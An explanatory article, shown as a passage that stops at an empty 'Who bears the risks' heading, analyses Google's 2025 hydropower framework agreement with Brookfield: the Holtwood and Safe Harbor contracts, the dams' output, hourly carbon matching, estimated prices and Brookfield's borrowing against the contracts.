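# Brookfield Renewable and Google's hydropower framework agreement of 2025

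## What Brookfield and Google agreed

On 15 July 2025 Google and Brookfield, one of the largest private owners of hydroelectric dams in the United States, announced an agreement that lets Google buy power from up to 3,000 megawatts of American hydropower. They signed the first two contracts that day, during the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit in Pittsburgh, a meeting on energy and artificial intelligence that President Trump attended. The contracts run for 20 years and cover two dams in Pennsylvania, Holtwood and Safe Harbor, with a combined capacity of 670 megawatts. According to the companies' announcement, Brookfield Renewable's *Brookfield and Google Sign Hydro Framework Agreement* (2025), the contracts represent more than $3 billion of power.

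Google is the buyer and wants the electricity for its data centres and other operations. It aims to match its electricity use with carbon-free generation every hour on every grid where it operates, a goal it calls 24/7 carbon-free energy. The sellers are two related companies. Brookfield Asset Management invests more than $1 trillion for pension funds, insurers and other clients. It operates Brookfield Renewable, which owns dams, wind and solar farms, batteries and a stake in the nuclear company Westinghouse. Investors can buy into Brookfield Renewable through either a listed partnership or a listed corporation. Johansen (2026), in *Brookfield Renewable Partners Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, reported that in November 2026 management was still collecting votes on a plan to merge the two. "Brookfield" in the announcement refers to both the asset manager and Brookfield Renewable.

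Google and Brookfield signed one framework agreement and, as far as outsiders can tell, two power purchase agreements (PPAs) under it. The framework agreement sets terms under which the companies can later sign separate contracts for individual plants. A PPA is a long-term contract to buy a plant's electricity, usually with the certificates that let the buyer count the power as clean, and sometimes with the plant's capacity, meaning a commitment that the plant will be available when the grid needs it. Jones Day, which advised the sellers, describes the framework and the PPAs as separate agreements in *Brookfield executes Hydro Framework Agreement and power purchase agreements with Google* (2025).

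A megawatt (MW) measures the rate of output, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that one megawatt of output produces in an hour. At full output, the two Pennsylvania dams would produce 670 MWh in an hour. The 3,000 MW in the headline is the total capacity Google may draw on. It is a poor guide to how much electricity Google will get, because a river seldom carries enough water to keep a dam at full output all year.

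### The published terms

Neither company has released the contracts, and nearly everything public about the terms comes from the announcement.

The framework agreement covers up to 3,000 MW of hydropower. The announcement gives no minimum, no timetable for reaching that ceiling and no expiry date. Brookfield called the agreement the world's largest corporate clean power deal for hydroelectricity. That ranking counts the full 3,000 MW, of which 22 percent is under signed contracts.

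The framework covers existing hydroelectric plants that "will be relicensed, overhauled, or upgraded" to extend their lives. On a plain reading, the "or" means that a plant can qualify because its owner is renewing its federal licence, even without a new turbine or any gain in output. Holtwood and Safe Harbor qualified this way, since the announcement describes them as facilities that Brookfield is relicensing.

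Brookfield and Google said they would look first in two regions, PJM and MISO, and could move into others. Each region is named after the organisation that runs its grid and wholesale power market. PJM covers much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, while MISO covers the middle of the continent, from the upper Midwest down to Louisiana. Both Pennsylvania dams are in PJM, and their contracts are to support Google's operations across that region. The announcement does not tie the power to any particular data centre.

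The deal also lets Brookfield keep supplying existing customers such as Amtrak, the national passenger railway, which takes power from Safe Harbor. Google therefore does not get all the electricity from the two dams. The 670 MW figure is the plants' combined capacity, and the companies have not published how they divide Safe Harbor's output.

### Who owes what

The two PPAs oblige Brookfield to supply power from the dams for 20 years and Google to pay for it. Nothing the companies have published obliges either of them to sign a contract for the other 2,330 MW or so.

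The announcement says only that Google "has the ability to procure" electricity from the plants. Jones Day uses the same phrase, but may have copied it from the press release. Brookfield's position became clearer two weeks later, in a call with analysts on 1 August, transcribed in Brookfield Renewable's *Q2 2025 Results* (2025). Asked about the acquisitions Brookfield might need to reach 3,000 MW, Connor Teskey, the chief executive of Brookfield Renewable, said the arrangement gives the company "a hunting license" to pursue dams as they come up for sale. He added that there is "the opportunity but not the obligation to deliver those incremental megawatts."

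Neither side has to use the agreement, but Teskey said earlier in the same call that framework agreements give Brookfield a close view of where the largest buyers will need power, and so a "backstop level of demand" in those places. A company that buys a dam without a customer risks power prices falling before it finds one. That risk is smaller if Google has already set out what it wants and roughly on what terms. Google presumably gets an early look at plants that its competitors also want, although neither company has described it that way.

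It is less clear whether Google could turn down a plant that met every agreed condition. Teskey spoke of pursuing dams "with confidence" when they fit the parameters of the framework, which suggests that Google's right to refuse is limited. But Wyatt Hartley, then head of Brookfield Renewable's North American business, described "presenting" capacity to Google, and said that a plant could go into the framework only if it was in a region that Google wanted. The framework probably settles many of the terms in advance and still lets Google choose plant by plant. This is an inference, because the actual conditions, including any price formula or deadline for Google to answer, are not public.

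Some of the press reported this option as a purchase. Utility Dive opened its report by saying that Google "will buy up to 3 GW" (3,000 MW). Google has agreed to buy power from 670 MW of capacity and may buy from more. The companies' own headline promised to "deliver up to 3,000 MW", which did little to prevent the mistake. ESG Today's *Google Signs Largest-Ever Corporate Hydropower Deal with Brookfield* avoided it by referring to an ability to procure the power.

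The $3 billion figure is the value of the electricity that Brookfield will sell to Google under the two contracts, so Utility Dive was right to call it revenue. The trade outlet Power Technology described the contracts as an investment of more than $3 billion by Google (samatharenigunta, 2025), but nothing in the announcement gives Google a share in the dams or commits it to pay for work on them.

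PV Tech's *Brookfield’s hydropower projects drive over US$400 million in renewable generation* made a larger error by describing the 3 GW as just under a third of a 10.5 GW agreement that Google and Brookfield had signed the year before. Brookfield signed that earlier agreement with Microsoft.

### The other 2,330 MW

On the August 2025 call, Hartley said that Brookfield was presenting another 300 MW of hydropower to Google that year and expected to contract it on "similarly attractive terms". A deal for all 300 MW would have brought the total to 970 MW. He said Brookfield would look to both dams it already owned and new investments for the rest of the framework. He added that the existing fleet might be enough to fill the whole framework if the plants were in places that suited Google.

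The 300 MW does not appear to have become a Google contract in 2025. Brookfield did sign a third 20-year hydropower contract that year, but with Microsoft. On the November call, transcribed in Brookfield Renewable's *BEP Q3 2025 Results* (2025), Teskey told analysts that the contract was for one of Brookfield's dams in PJM. It came under the two companies' 2024 framework for more than 10.5 GW of renewable capacity. When an analyst asked why Microsoft had chosen an existing dam over new wind and solar, Teskey replied that the framework had always allowed for hydropower and that more could follow.

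In January 2026, Teskey counted three 20-year hydropower contracts with "hyperscalers", companies such as Google and Microsoft that run data centres on an enormous scale, in Brookfield Renewable's *Q4 2025 Results* (2026). Holtwood, Safe Harbor and the Microsoft dam account for all three, so Google had no other such contract by that date.

Brookfield sold a PJM dam's power to Microsoft a few months after the Google framework agreement, so either Google has no exclusive claim on Brookfield's hydropower in PJM or it declined that plant. Brookfield has not disclosed whether the dam was part of the 300 MW it was showing Google, so either explanation is possible.

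The count has not changed in 2026. Brookfield Renewable (2026) named the purchase of Boralex, another renewable power company, as the highlight of its first quarter. In its second-quarter results, Brookfield Renewable (2026) reported PPAs for about 2,600 MW, but these were for development projects, and the only hydropower contracting it described was a provincial programme in Ontario. In AllMind's transcript of the accompanying call, *Q2 2026 Brookfield Renewable Corp Earnings Call*, the only Google hydropower contract mentioned is the 2025 one at Safe Harbor. In Johansen's account of the November call, the hydropower news was about dry weather in Ontario and Colombia, and gains from selling dams.

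Google's contracted total probably still stood at 670 MW in early November 2026, almost sixteen months after the announcement. Brookfield publicized the first two contracts prominently and had good reason to publicize a third, though it could have signed a small one without announcing it.

Geography may be part of the explanation. Asked in January 2026 about turmoil in the PJM market, Teskey said that Brookfield had "already contracted our hydro fleet in the PJM region" through the Google agreement. If he meant that literally, Brookfield has little hydropower left to sell in PJM, the region where Google most wanted to buy, and most of the remaining 2,330 MW would have to come from MISO, other regions or dams that Brookfield does not yet own.

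Teskey said on the same call that buyers had focused on PJM and MISO for about two years but were "increasingly looking now beyond those two markets". Brookfield would therefore probably look for dams in places that the industry had treated as secondary, buy them, improve how they run and sell their power again under its framework agreements. The plan is coherent, but by November 2026 it had produced no visible result for Google. Brookfield had meanwhile finished selling a group of dams it regarded as non-core in Maine, which is outside both markets. Those dams may have been unsuitable for other reasons, but selling dams outside PJM and MISO is somewhat at odds with expecting customers to want more hydropower there soon.

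There is also some reason to doubt that Brookfield's existing dams could fill the framework soon. In November 2025 Teskey put the hydropower generation coming up for new contracts at about five terawatt-hours, or five million MWh. Suppose that this is a yearly figure, and that the plants average 40 percent of their full output over a year. Five terawatt-hours would then correspond to about 1,400 MW of dams:

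5,000,000 MWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.40) ≈ 1,430 MW

That is well short of 2,330 MW, even if Google took all of it. The assumptions are rough, and more plants will become available as older contracts end. But Brookfield would probably have to look for more hydropower capacity to supply the full amount in the framework.

### Why a technology company wanted old dams

Google and its competitors used to sign contracts mainly with new wind and solar farms. On the August 2025 call, Hartley said the hyperscalers had extended their buying to hydropower and nuclear power "at scale" to complement wind and solar, which they still wanted in large amounts.

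Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data centre energy, said in the announcement that the deal would help ensure a clean energy supply in the PJM region, where Google operates. She called hydropower a "proven, low-cost technology" that offers dependable, carbon-free electricity. The announcement also linked the deal to Google's aim to run on carbon-free energy around the clock. Solar panels produce no power at night and wind farms produce little on still days, so a company that wants clean power every hour needs another source to cover the gaps. The two dams' ability to do this depends on the river's flow.

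Brookfield has explained itself at greater length than Google. Teskey said in the announcement that growing demand from digitalisation and artificial intelligence would require large amounts of power from a range of sources. On the August call, he told analysts that obtaining power had become the bottleneck for technology companies' cloud and AI businesses. He also said that these customers had grown more sophisticated. They used to contract mostly for electricity "as produced", meaning whatever a wind or solar farm generated, but now more often asked for power at all hours and for contracts that included a plant's capacity as well as its energy.

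Existing dams also avoid the delays of new construction. Teskey said that in some markets, nobody could start a project and expect it to serve a customer any time soon, because connecting new plants to the grid is difficult. Holtwood and Safe Harbor are already connected, so Google can contract for their power without waiting for construction.

Brookfield's account of the market deserves some skepticism, because the company profits when investors believe that buyers are competing for its dams, and a 20-year contract lets it borrow more against them. The signed contracts are better evidence of demand than Brookfield's statements. Within a few months of each other, two of the world's largest technology companies committed to buying power from old dams in the same region.

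The shift to hydropower weakens Google's environmental case, and Teskey came close to acknowledging this on the November 2025 call. He listed additionality among the advantages that had drawn hyperscalers to wind and solar, meaning that a purchase creates clean power that would not otherwise exist. For hydropower he listed scale, steady output and cleanliness, but not additionality.

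## How much power the two dams supply, and when

Holtwood and Safe Harbor can produce 670 MW when the Susquehanna River carries enough water to run every turbine. Over a year they average about 213 MW, a little under a third of that. The operators can shift some of this output to other times of day, but they cannot save water from a wet spring for a dry summer.

### Two dams on one river

The dams stand eight miles apart in southern Pennsylvania, with Safe Harbor upstream. Holtwood opened in 1910, and a previous owner finished a second powerhouse there in 2013 that roughly doubled its capacity. *Review of Application for LIHI Recertification of the Holtwood Hydroelectric Project* (Russo, 2022), written for an institute that certifies dams on environmental criteria, put the total at 252 MW. Safe Harbor opened in 1931, gained five more turbines in the mid-1980s and now has about 417.5 MW. The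 two figures add up to about the 670 MW in the announcement.

A dam makes power by holding the river higher on one side than on the other. Water drops through turbines, which spin generators, and the output depends on how much water passes and how far it falls. According to Russo, Holtwood's turbines can together pass 61,500 cubic feet per second (cfs), or about 1,740 cubic metres. Suppose that the water falls 16 metres, slightly less than the height of the dam, and that the machinery turns 90 percent of its energy into electricity:

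1,000 kg/m³ × 9.81 m/s² × 1,740 m³/s × 16 m × 0.90 ≈ 246 MW

That is close to the plant's rated 252 MW. The height of the fall changes fairly little from day to day, so output depends mostly on the river's flow.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses most non-federal hydroelectric dams in the United States, has used lower ratings. In a licence for another dam on the river, FERC (2015) listed Holtwood at 195.5 MW and Safe Harbor at about 380 MW, or 576 MW together. Most of the difference at Holtwood comes from the two large turbines in the new powerhouse. Kleinschmidt, an engineering consultancy, listed them at 40.3 MW each in its *Supporting Information for Low Impact Hydropower Institute's Certification Questionnaire* (2013), while Russo gave 66 to 67 MW. The higher rating is more plausible because the two turbines can pass nearly as much water as the ten main turbines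 in the old powerhouse, which produce 118 MW in total. The choice of rating does not affect how many megawatt-hours the plant produces.

Two of Safe Harbor's 14 generating units supply Amtrak's trains with current that alternates 25 times a second (25 Hz), whereas the American grid runs at 60 Hz. A converter at the dam can turn surplus railway power into grid power, or the reverse. If the two units are the same size as the other large turbines from the dam's early years, they account for about 66 MW, or 16 percent of Safe Harbor's capacity.

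### How much water the lakes can hold back

Each dam has a lake behind it, but the lakes are small for a river of this size. Russo reported that Lake Aldred, behind Holtwood, can store 15,224 acre-feet of usable water, enough for about six hours of generation. The six hours appear to predate the new powerhouse. The stored water could supply a flow of 184,210 cfs for one hour, so with every turbine running and no water coming in, it would last three hours:

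184,210 cfs-hours ÷ 61,500 cfs ≈ 3 hours

The old powerhouse alone could run on the lake's reserve for nearly six hours. From mid-May to mid-September, Brookfield has to keep the lake high enough for boating, which reduces the usable depth from 6.25 feet to 2.25 feet, enough for roughly one hour at full output.

Safe Harbor's releases supply nearly all the water that reaches Holtwood, so Brookfield can run the two plants together. Brookfield can also use Safe Harbor's reservoir, Lake Clarke, to adjust the timing of the flow within federal limits. In 2014 the operator had to ask FERC for permission to raise the lake's normal maximum summer water level by 0.4 feet, about 12 centimetres.

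Engineers call plants like these "run-of-river" because over a day or so they release about as much water as arrives. According to FERC's *Order Issuing New Major License* (1980), Holtwood's operator drew the lake down on weekdays during the hours of greatest demand, and nearly all the water that entered in a day left the same day. The routine has changed little. Russo described Brookfield as holding back inflow for peak hours of the day or week, and Kleinschmidt noted that the plant's schedule is set a day ahead.

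Storing water from one season to the next would take a far larger reservoir than Lake Aldred. When the river runs at 60,000 cfs, it brings almost eight times as much water to Holtwood in a day as the lake can store. Water that the turbines cannot use goes over the dam.

The river's flow varies widely. FERC's 1980 order recorded a flood of 1.1 million cfs in 1972, about 18 times what Holtwood's turbines can pass today. Its drought figure, the lowest weekly flow expected about once in ten years, was 2,500 cfs, enough to run Holtwood at an average of about 10 MW. In 1980 the operator normally shut the plant on weekends when the flow was very low.

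### What the dams produce in a year

The Hydropower Reform Coalition, which campaigns for better environmental conditions at dams, has published each plant's average yearly generation in *Holtwood P-1881* and *Safe Harbor P-1025*. Dividing that figure by what the plant would generate at full output all year gives its capacity factor, and dividing it by the 8,760 hours in a year gives its average power output.

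| Plant | Capacity | Average yearly output | Capacity factor | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtwood | 247.3 MW | 716,258 MWh | 33% | 82 MW |
| Safe Harbor | 417.5 MW | 1,149,684 MWh | 31% | 131 MW |
| Both | 664.8 MW | 1,865,942 MWh | 32% | 213 MW |

These averages are approximate, and Holtwood's may be too low. The coalition does not give the years they cover. Its Holtwood page lists the larger capacity but describes the expansion as something the owner is still seeking, so the average may include years before the new turbines started. If Holtwood now produces a quarter more than the table shows, the average for both dams would rise to about 233 MW, still only 35 percent of capacity. For Safe Harbor, an industry profile by Power Technology gave 1,088,000 MWh, about 5 percent less than the coalition's figure. That profile is weak support because it also lists a 55-metre water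 drop at a dam 23 metres high.

A 1980 FERC estimate helps explain why the capacity factors are so low. FERC expected Holtwood to produce 581,500 MWh a year from 107.2 MW, a capacity factor of 62 percent. Holtwood's capacity has since more than doubled, but the coalition's figure for average annual output is only 23 percent higher than FERC's estimate. The old plant was small for the river and could run near full output for much of the year. The new turbines raised peak output and added most when the river was high, by using water that used to go over the dam. They could add little during a drought.

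### Dispatchable, but not firm

In *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026), the financial data company S&P Global presented the Brookfield agreement as part of Google's search for energy that is "ideally clean, firm and dispatchable." Firm power is available whenever it is needed, whatever the weather. Dispatchable power can be raised or lowered by the operator on request, within limits. Baseload power, which people often confuse with both, comes from plants that run at a steady level around the clock, as most nuclear plants do.

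Brookfield can choose when the two dams generate power, within a range of a few hours. It can hold water back overnight and use it in the late afternoon, whereas a solar or wind farm would need a battery to store power for later. Kleinschmidt described an agreement that limits this flexibility, under which Holtwood would always release at least 800 cubic feet per second and pass enough water each day for the next dam downstream to meet its own minimum.

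The two dams' output follows the river and the daily peak in demand, so they are not baseload plants. They are not firm either, because a long dry spell cuts their output however well Brookfield runs them. When the companies announced the deal, Google's head of data centre energy called hydropower dependable. That is fair if it means that the machinery is proven and that Brookfield knows roughly what it can deliver the next day, but it does not mean that output will be the same in August as in April.

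PJM, which runs the regional grid, has its own way of measuring how far it can rely on a plant. It multiplies the plant's capacity by a percentage that reflects how much the plant can contribute when the grid is closest to running short. The result is "unforced capacity", which the American Public Power Association, a utility trade body, defines as a plant's maximum output adjusted for its estimated reliability at times of highest risk. The newest percentages come from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*, where ELCC stands for effective load carrying capability:

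| Type of plant | Rating |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% |
| Gas combined cycle | 75% |
| Four-hour battery | 57% |
| Onshore wind | 37% |
| Intermittent hydropower | 34% |
| Solar that tracks the sun | 7% |

PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* had rated intermittent hydropower at 35 percent. At 34 percent, 670 MW of dams would count as about 228 MW.

Holtwood and Safe Harbor may well have higher ratings than that. PJM rates hydropower plants with storage individually, and its draft definitions counted water in the pond behind a dam as storage (PJM, 2020). Both dams hold back water for peak hours, so PJM probably rates them individually, but their ratings are not public.

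The timing of shortages also favors the dams, because PJM's models place most of the risk in winter. In PJM's projection for 2027, the conditions of 7 January 2014 alone accounted for 35 percent of the shortage risk. In January, the Susquehanna usually carries more water than in late summer, and Brookfield can use the full depth of Lake Aldred. But three consecutive days in December 2022 also stood out in the projection, and a few hours of stored water would not last through a cold spell that long.

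### Matching a data centre hour by hour

The dams feed the PJM grid, where their electricity mixes with power from other generators. Google's data centres draw from the same grid, and no dedicated line connects them to the dams. Google's claim to the dams' power is based on its contracts and on certificates, each of which represents one megawatt-hour of clean generation.

Most companies add up their certificates and their consumption over a whole year. Hourly matching is stricter, because a certificate counts only against electricity that the company used in the hour when the plant produced it. Take a data centre that draws a constant 250 MW, or 6,000 MWh a day, and assume for simplicity that Google receives everything the dams produce. At full output Holtwood makes about 4.1 kilowatts for each cfs of water. If Safe Harbor does the same, the dams could match this much of the load on three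 sample days:

| River flow | Average output | Energy in the day | Load matched at steady output | Gap in each hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, 60,000 cfs | 492 MW | 11,800 MWh | 100% | None |
| Low, 10,000 cfs | 82 MW | 1,970 MWh | 33% | 168 MW |
| Drought, 2,500 cfs | 20 MW | 490 MWh | 8% | 230 MW |

On the high-flow day the dams produce nearly twice what the data centre needs, but a battery could store the surplus only for some hours, not from spring until August. On the low-flow day the dams supply about a third of the electricity the data centre needs. The other two thirds could come from Google's contracts for wind, solar or nuclear power. If those don't supply enough, the rest comes from the general mix on the grid, which includes gas and coal.

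Running the dams for peak demand can make their output match the data centre's load less well. If the lakes could hold enough water on the low-flow day, Brookfield could release it all in four hours, generating about 490 MW. The data centre's load is a constant 250 MW, so it could not use the rest, and the share of its load with matching clean power would fall from 33 percent with a steady flow to 17 percent. Brookfield would probably earn more this way, and the grid would get more power when it needed it most.

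Annual accounting hides the variation in the dams' output. In an average year they produce 85 percent of the electricity a 250 MW data centre uses, and a company using annual accounting could claim that whole share. Hourly accounting would give a lower figure, because surplus power from wet days could not offset shortfalls at other times.

### Google's round-the-clock goal

Google's own figures differ widely between the two methods. Its chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), said in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that the company had bought enough renewable energy in 2025 to match 100 percent of its electricity use for the ninth year running. S&P Global reported that, measured hourly, carbon-free sources supplied an average of 65 percent of the electricity at Google's data centres, down from 66 percent in 2024.

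The share slipped because Google's electricity use grew so fast, rising by 37 percent in 2025. S&P Global put its data centres' consumption at 42 million MWh, and the two dams' combined average output would cover about 4 percent of that. Brandt described the goal of carbon-free energy around the clock as "intentionally aspirational" and said that reaching Google's climate goals was "getting harder" because the company was building AI infrastructure faster than grids were becoming clean.

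The trade publication Trellis reported in *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* that Google has begun to use certificates that record the hour when electricity was generated, but that their supply is still limited. Brandt told Trellis that the company had not ruled out natural gas for new data centres in the short term.

### New accounting rules for purchased electricity

Hourly matching is currently voluntary for Google, but it could become an accounting rule. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which publishes widely used standards for corporate emissions, is revising its Scope 2 rules for purchased electricity. Its *Public Consultation Scope 2* (2025) proposed that large companies could count a certificate only against electricity used in the same hour, and only if the plant could plausibly deliver power to the place of use. Smaller companies could keep annual or monthly matching.

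Holtwood and Safe Harbor would probably pass the delivery test for at least some of Google's data centres in PJM. The number of data centres depends on which map of American grid regions the organisation adopts. One map follows the wholesale markets and would treat PJM as a single region, while another, from the Environmental Protection Agency, divides PJM's territory into several.

The proposal sets no age limit for plants, but a company could claim only its proportional share of plants that customers already have to support, such as publicly owned dams and plants whose costs a monopoly utility recovers through its rates. Brookfield's dams are privately owned and sell their power under commercial contracts, so this limit would probably not apply to them unless their certificates went towards a state's clean-energy mandate.

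GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reported nearly 1,100 responses to the proposal and low support for hourly matching as drafted, especially among companies. Many respondents worried that the cost and difficulty would discourage voluntary purchases of clean power. In July 2026 the organisation's standards board asked for more work on several possible approaches. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now, according to Trellis. Business Renewables Centre-Canada, which follows corporate clean-energy buying, expects the next public consultation on the rules in the second quarter of 2027.

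Some respondents wanted to go further and allow claims only on electricity from newer plants. Such a rule could exclude most or all of the output of the two dams, which opened in 1910 and 1931, though Holtwood's 2013 turbines might be more likely to qualify. Google might still be able to claim the dams' electricity, because the draft includes a "legacy clause" that would let companies keep counting existing long-term contracts. Respondents broadly supported this clause. The organisation has yet to settle the terms that would determine whether it covers contracts signed in July 2025, and for how much of their 20 years.

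## How the contracts pay and what Brookfield borrowed against them

Google and Brookfield have not published the price of the dams' electricity, but the announced value of the contracts implies an average of about $80 per MWh. Brookfield has outlined the payment terms and told investors how much it borrowed once it had Google as a customer.

### What Google has agreed to pay for

On the January 2026 call, Teskey described Brookfield Renewable's three new hydropower contracts, two with Google and one with Microsoft, as 20-year "take-or-pay" contracts linked to inflation. In August 2025, Hartley told analysts that the Google contracts brought "strong all-in prices". An all-in price usually covers everything the buyer receives, but Brookfield has not said whether Google gets certificates and capacity as well as energy.

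Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for the agreed power whether or not it uses it, so Google would still owe Brookfield the money if it closed a data centre or found cheaper electricity. The term doesn't specify what happens when the river is low and Brookfield has less power to deliver. Google might pay only for what the dams produce, in which case Brookfield's income would fall in a dry year. Brookfield might instead owe a fixed amount of power and have to buy the shortfall on the market. Or Google might pay a fixed fee for the use of the dams, regardless of rainfall. Utility Dive reported that the contracts are for the dams' "output", which suggests that Google pays for what they produce, but one word in a news report is weak evidence.

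The inflation link is just as vague. The price could follow an official index in full or only in part, or it could stop rising at a cap.

Teskey also said that some of the three contracts start only "in a couple of years when the existing contracts roll off", but did not say which ones. Google may therefore not yet be paying for power from both dams, and its 20-year contracts could run into the late 2040s.

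### An estimate of the price

Dividing the value of the contracts by the electricity sold over 20 years gives an average price. With the Hydropower Reform Coalition's output figures for the two dams, the sum is:

$3,000,000,000 ÷ (20 × 1,865,942 MWh) ≈ $80 per MWh

The result depends heavily on the volume. At 1.8 million MWh a year it would be $83, and at 2.2 million it would be $68. Other uncertainties move it too:

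| Assumption | Average price per MWh |
|---|---|
| $3 billion, average output of both dams | $80 |
| Holtwood produces a quarter more than its published average | $73 |
| The contracts are worth $3.3 billion | $88 |
| Amtrak takes 16% of Safe Harbor's output | $89 |
| $3.3 billion, and Amtrak takes 16% | $98 |

The $3.3 billion is an example, because Brookfield Renewable announced only "over $3 billion". The 16 percent is the railway units' approximate share of Safe Harbor's capacity, and Amtrak's actual share of the energy could be quite different.

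Inflation matters as much as any of these. If the $3 billion includes price increases of 2 percent a year, an average of $80 would mean about $66 in the first year and $96 in the last. If Brookfield instead left future inflation out of the total, the price would start at $80 and reach about $117.

Part of the money may also be for capacity. At PJM's general rating for intermittent hydropower, the two dams would count as about 228 MW. At the July 2025 auction price of about $329 per MW per day, that capacity would earn roughly $27 million a year, or $15 for each MWh the dams produce. If Google's price includes capacity, about $65 of the $80 is left for energy and certificates. If it doesn't, Brookfield can sell the capacity separately and earn that money in addition to the $3 billion.

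PJM's average wholesale energy price was roughly $34 per MWh in 2024 and around $50 in 2025. Google therefore appears to be paying well above recent energy prices, even after allowing for the value of capacity. The difference would pay for certificates and 20 years of protection against higher prices.

On the January call, Nelson Ng, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, put Brookfield's realised price for US hydropower at about $83 per MWh, flat on the year before. Teskey replied that it should rise as the new contracts began, but a contract that started at $66 would seem to lower the average. Perhaps the two Pennsylvania dams had been earning much less than the rest of the fleet, so that even $66 was an improvement. Otherwise the starting price must be higher, because the contracts are worth well over $3 billion, Google gets less of the power, or the total leaves out inflation. Teskey's reply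 is some reason to think that $80 is closer to the starting price than to the 20-year average, though he was speaking about all three contracts.

### Why Brookfield could get a good price

PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to be available in a later year. In the July 2024 auction, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per MW per day, so both companies knew when they negotiated that capacity had become scarce. A week after they signed, the July 2025 auction closed at PJM's price cap of about $329. On the August call, Teskey said that result was "indicative of that supply-demand imbalance" that Brookfield had already seen in most of its markets. The December 2025 auction also reached its cap, at about $333.

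The shortage continued into 2026. PJM (2026) announced in July that its auction for 2028/2029 had secured 138,318 MW of unforced capacity, 6,831 MW short of its target. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* that the price had again reached the cap. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy told him that the system was failing to bring new capacity online. Owners of existing plants benefit because they collect the high price without building anything.

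Data centres account for much of the pressure. PJM expects their demand could grow by 70,000 MW by 2038, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*.

In January 2026 the White House's energy council and the governors of PJM's 13 states called for a special purchase of new capacity, which the press called a backstop auction. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes the plan as of late October. PJM would offer contracts of up to 15 years, averaging no more than $555 per MW per day, and charge the cost to the large users whose growth caused the shortage. FERC accepted most of the plan in September but suspended it for five months to settle some details. PJM now aims to open bidding on 1 March 2027 and publish the results on 10 May.

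PJM's backstop purchase may turn out to be small. Utilities have cut their forecasts of demand from large users, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM might need as little as 630 MW, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. Forecast revisions can shrink the estimated shortfall by nine tenths, so it is an unreliable guide to prices in the 2040s.

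Brookfield has less reason to worry about this than an owner without contracts. When an analyst asked about the backstop auction in January, Teskey said that the Google agreement "really insulates us from any near-term market impacts" on the PJM hydropower fleet. That is plausible for the output Google has agreed to buy, but the agreement also means that Google keeps the benefit if prices in PJM rise much faster than inflation.

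### How upfinancing works

Upfinancing is Brookfield's word for borrowing more against a plant once a better contract has made its income larger or safer. The income of a dam that sells at market prices varies from year to year, so lenders keep the loan small enough for the owner to repay in poor years. With a 20-year contract and a customer as wealthy as Google, they can accept a smaller margin between the dam's income and its debt payments. The owner borrows more, repays any old loan and can spend the rest.

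A made-up plant shows the size of the effect. Assume a 20-year loan at 6 percent interest, repaid in equal yearly amounts:

| Plant's situation | Yearly income after costs | Income lenders require per $1 of loan payments | Possible loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells at market prices | $100 million | $2.00 | $570 million |
| Same income under a long contract | $100 million | $1.40 | $820 million |
| Long contract at a higher price | $120 million | $1.40 | $980 million |

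The safer income raises the possible loan by $250 million, and the higher price adds another $160 million. The dam itself hasn't changed.

Brookfield puts the borrowed money into other projects, and it has disclosed no commitment to spend any of it on Holtwood or Safe Harbor. On the November 2025 call, Teskey said that Brookfield Renewable aims for returns of 12 to 15 percent overall and more than 15 percent on new construction. If it can borrow against a dam at 6 percent and meet those targets, its shareholders keep the difference, but it must repay the larger loan even if the new projects earn less than expected.

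### The loans of 2025 and 2026

Within months of signing with Google, Brookfield borrowed more against both dams, Holtwood and Safe Harbor. Brookfield Renewable reported in its third-quarter 2025 results that these loans and new borrowing against a third hydropower business raised about $1.1 billion, of which its share was about $400 million. The rest went to co-owners, which in Brookfield's deals often include funds that Brookfield Asset Management runs for outside investors. Brookfield said the loans were more than five times oversubscribed, meaning investors wanted to lend several times the amount on offer. It also said the loans kept high investment-grade ratings, which agencies give to debt they consider unlikely to default.

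The third loan had nothing to do with Google. Brookfield's results described the plant only as "delivering power into PJM", but Patrick Taylor, the chief financial officer, identified it on the call as Smoky Mountain. According to Water Power Magazine's *Smoky Mountain Holdings secures 435 million in financing*, Smoky Mountain is a joint venture with Argo Infrastructure Partners. It owns four dams and has a ten-year contract with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company with its own grid outside PJM. Some of the power may still reach PJM, or Brookfield may have described the plant imprecisely.

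Brookfield did not say how much of the $1.1 billion each of the three raised. If the $435 million in the magazine's report is the Smoky Mountain loan that Taylor meant, and all of it was new money, Holtwood and Safe Harbor together raised about $665 million. They raised more if part of that loan replaced older debt.

A larger deal followed in the second quarter of 2026. On the July call, transcribed in Brookfield Renewable's *BEP Q2 2026 Results* (2026), Taylor said the company had refinanced its "safe harbor hydro portfolio" for about $1.2 billion on the strength of the Google contract. It was the company's largest private placement, a sale of debt directly to a small group of large investors. About $700 million was upfinancing, of which $200 million went to Brookfield Renewable. The rest of the $1.2 billion, about $500 million, presumably replaced existing debt.

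The $700 million may overlap with the $1.1 billion from 2025, so the two shouldn't be added together. Taylor called the $700 million an "aggregate" figure, which could mean the total for several plants or a running total that includes Safe Harbor's borrowing the year before.

Brookfield has not listed the plants in the portfolio either, but it probably includes others besides Safe Harbor, with Holtwood an obvious candidate. Contracts worth $3 billion bring in $150 million a year, and Safe Harbor's share by output would be about $92 million. Interest on $1.2 billion at an assumed 6 percent would take $72 million of that, leaving only $20 million to run the dam and repay the loan. Few lenders would accept such a thin margin, so Safe Harbor is unlikely to be the only plant unless it earns much more than the $3 billion implies. However, Taylor linked the refinancing to "a 20-year contract with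 Google", in the singular, which fits Safe Harbor alone.

### Who bears the risks

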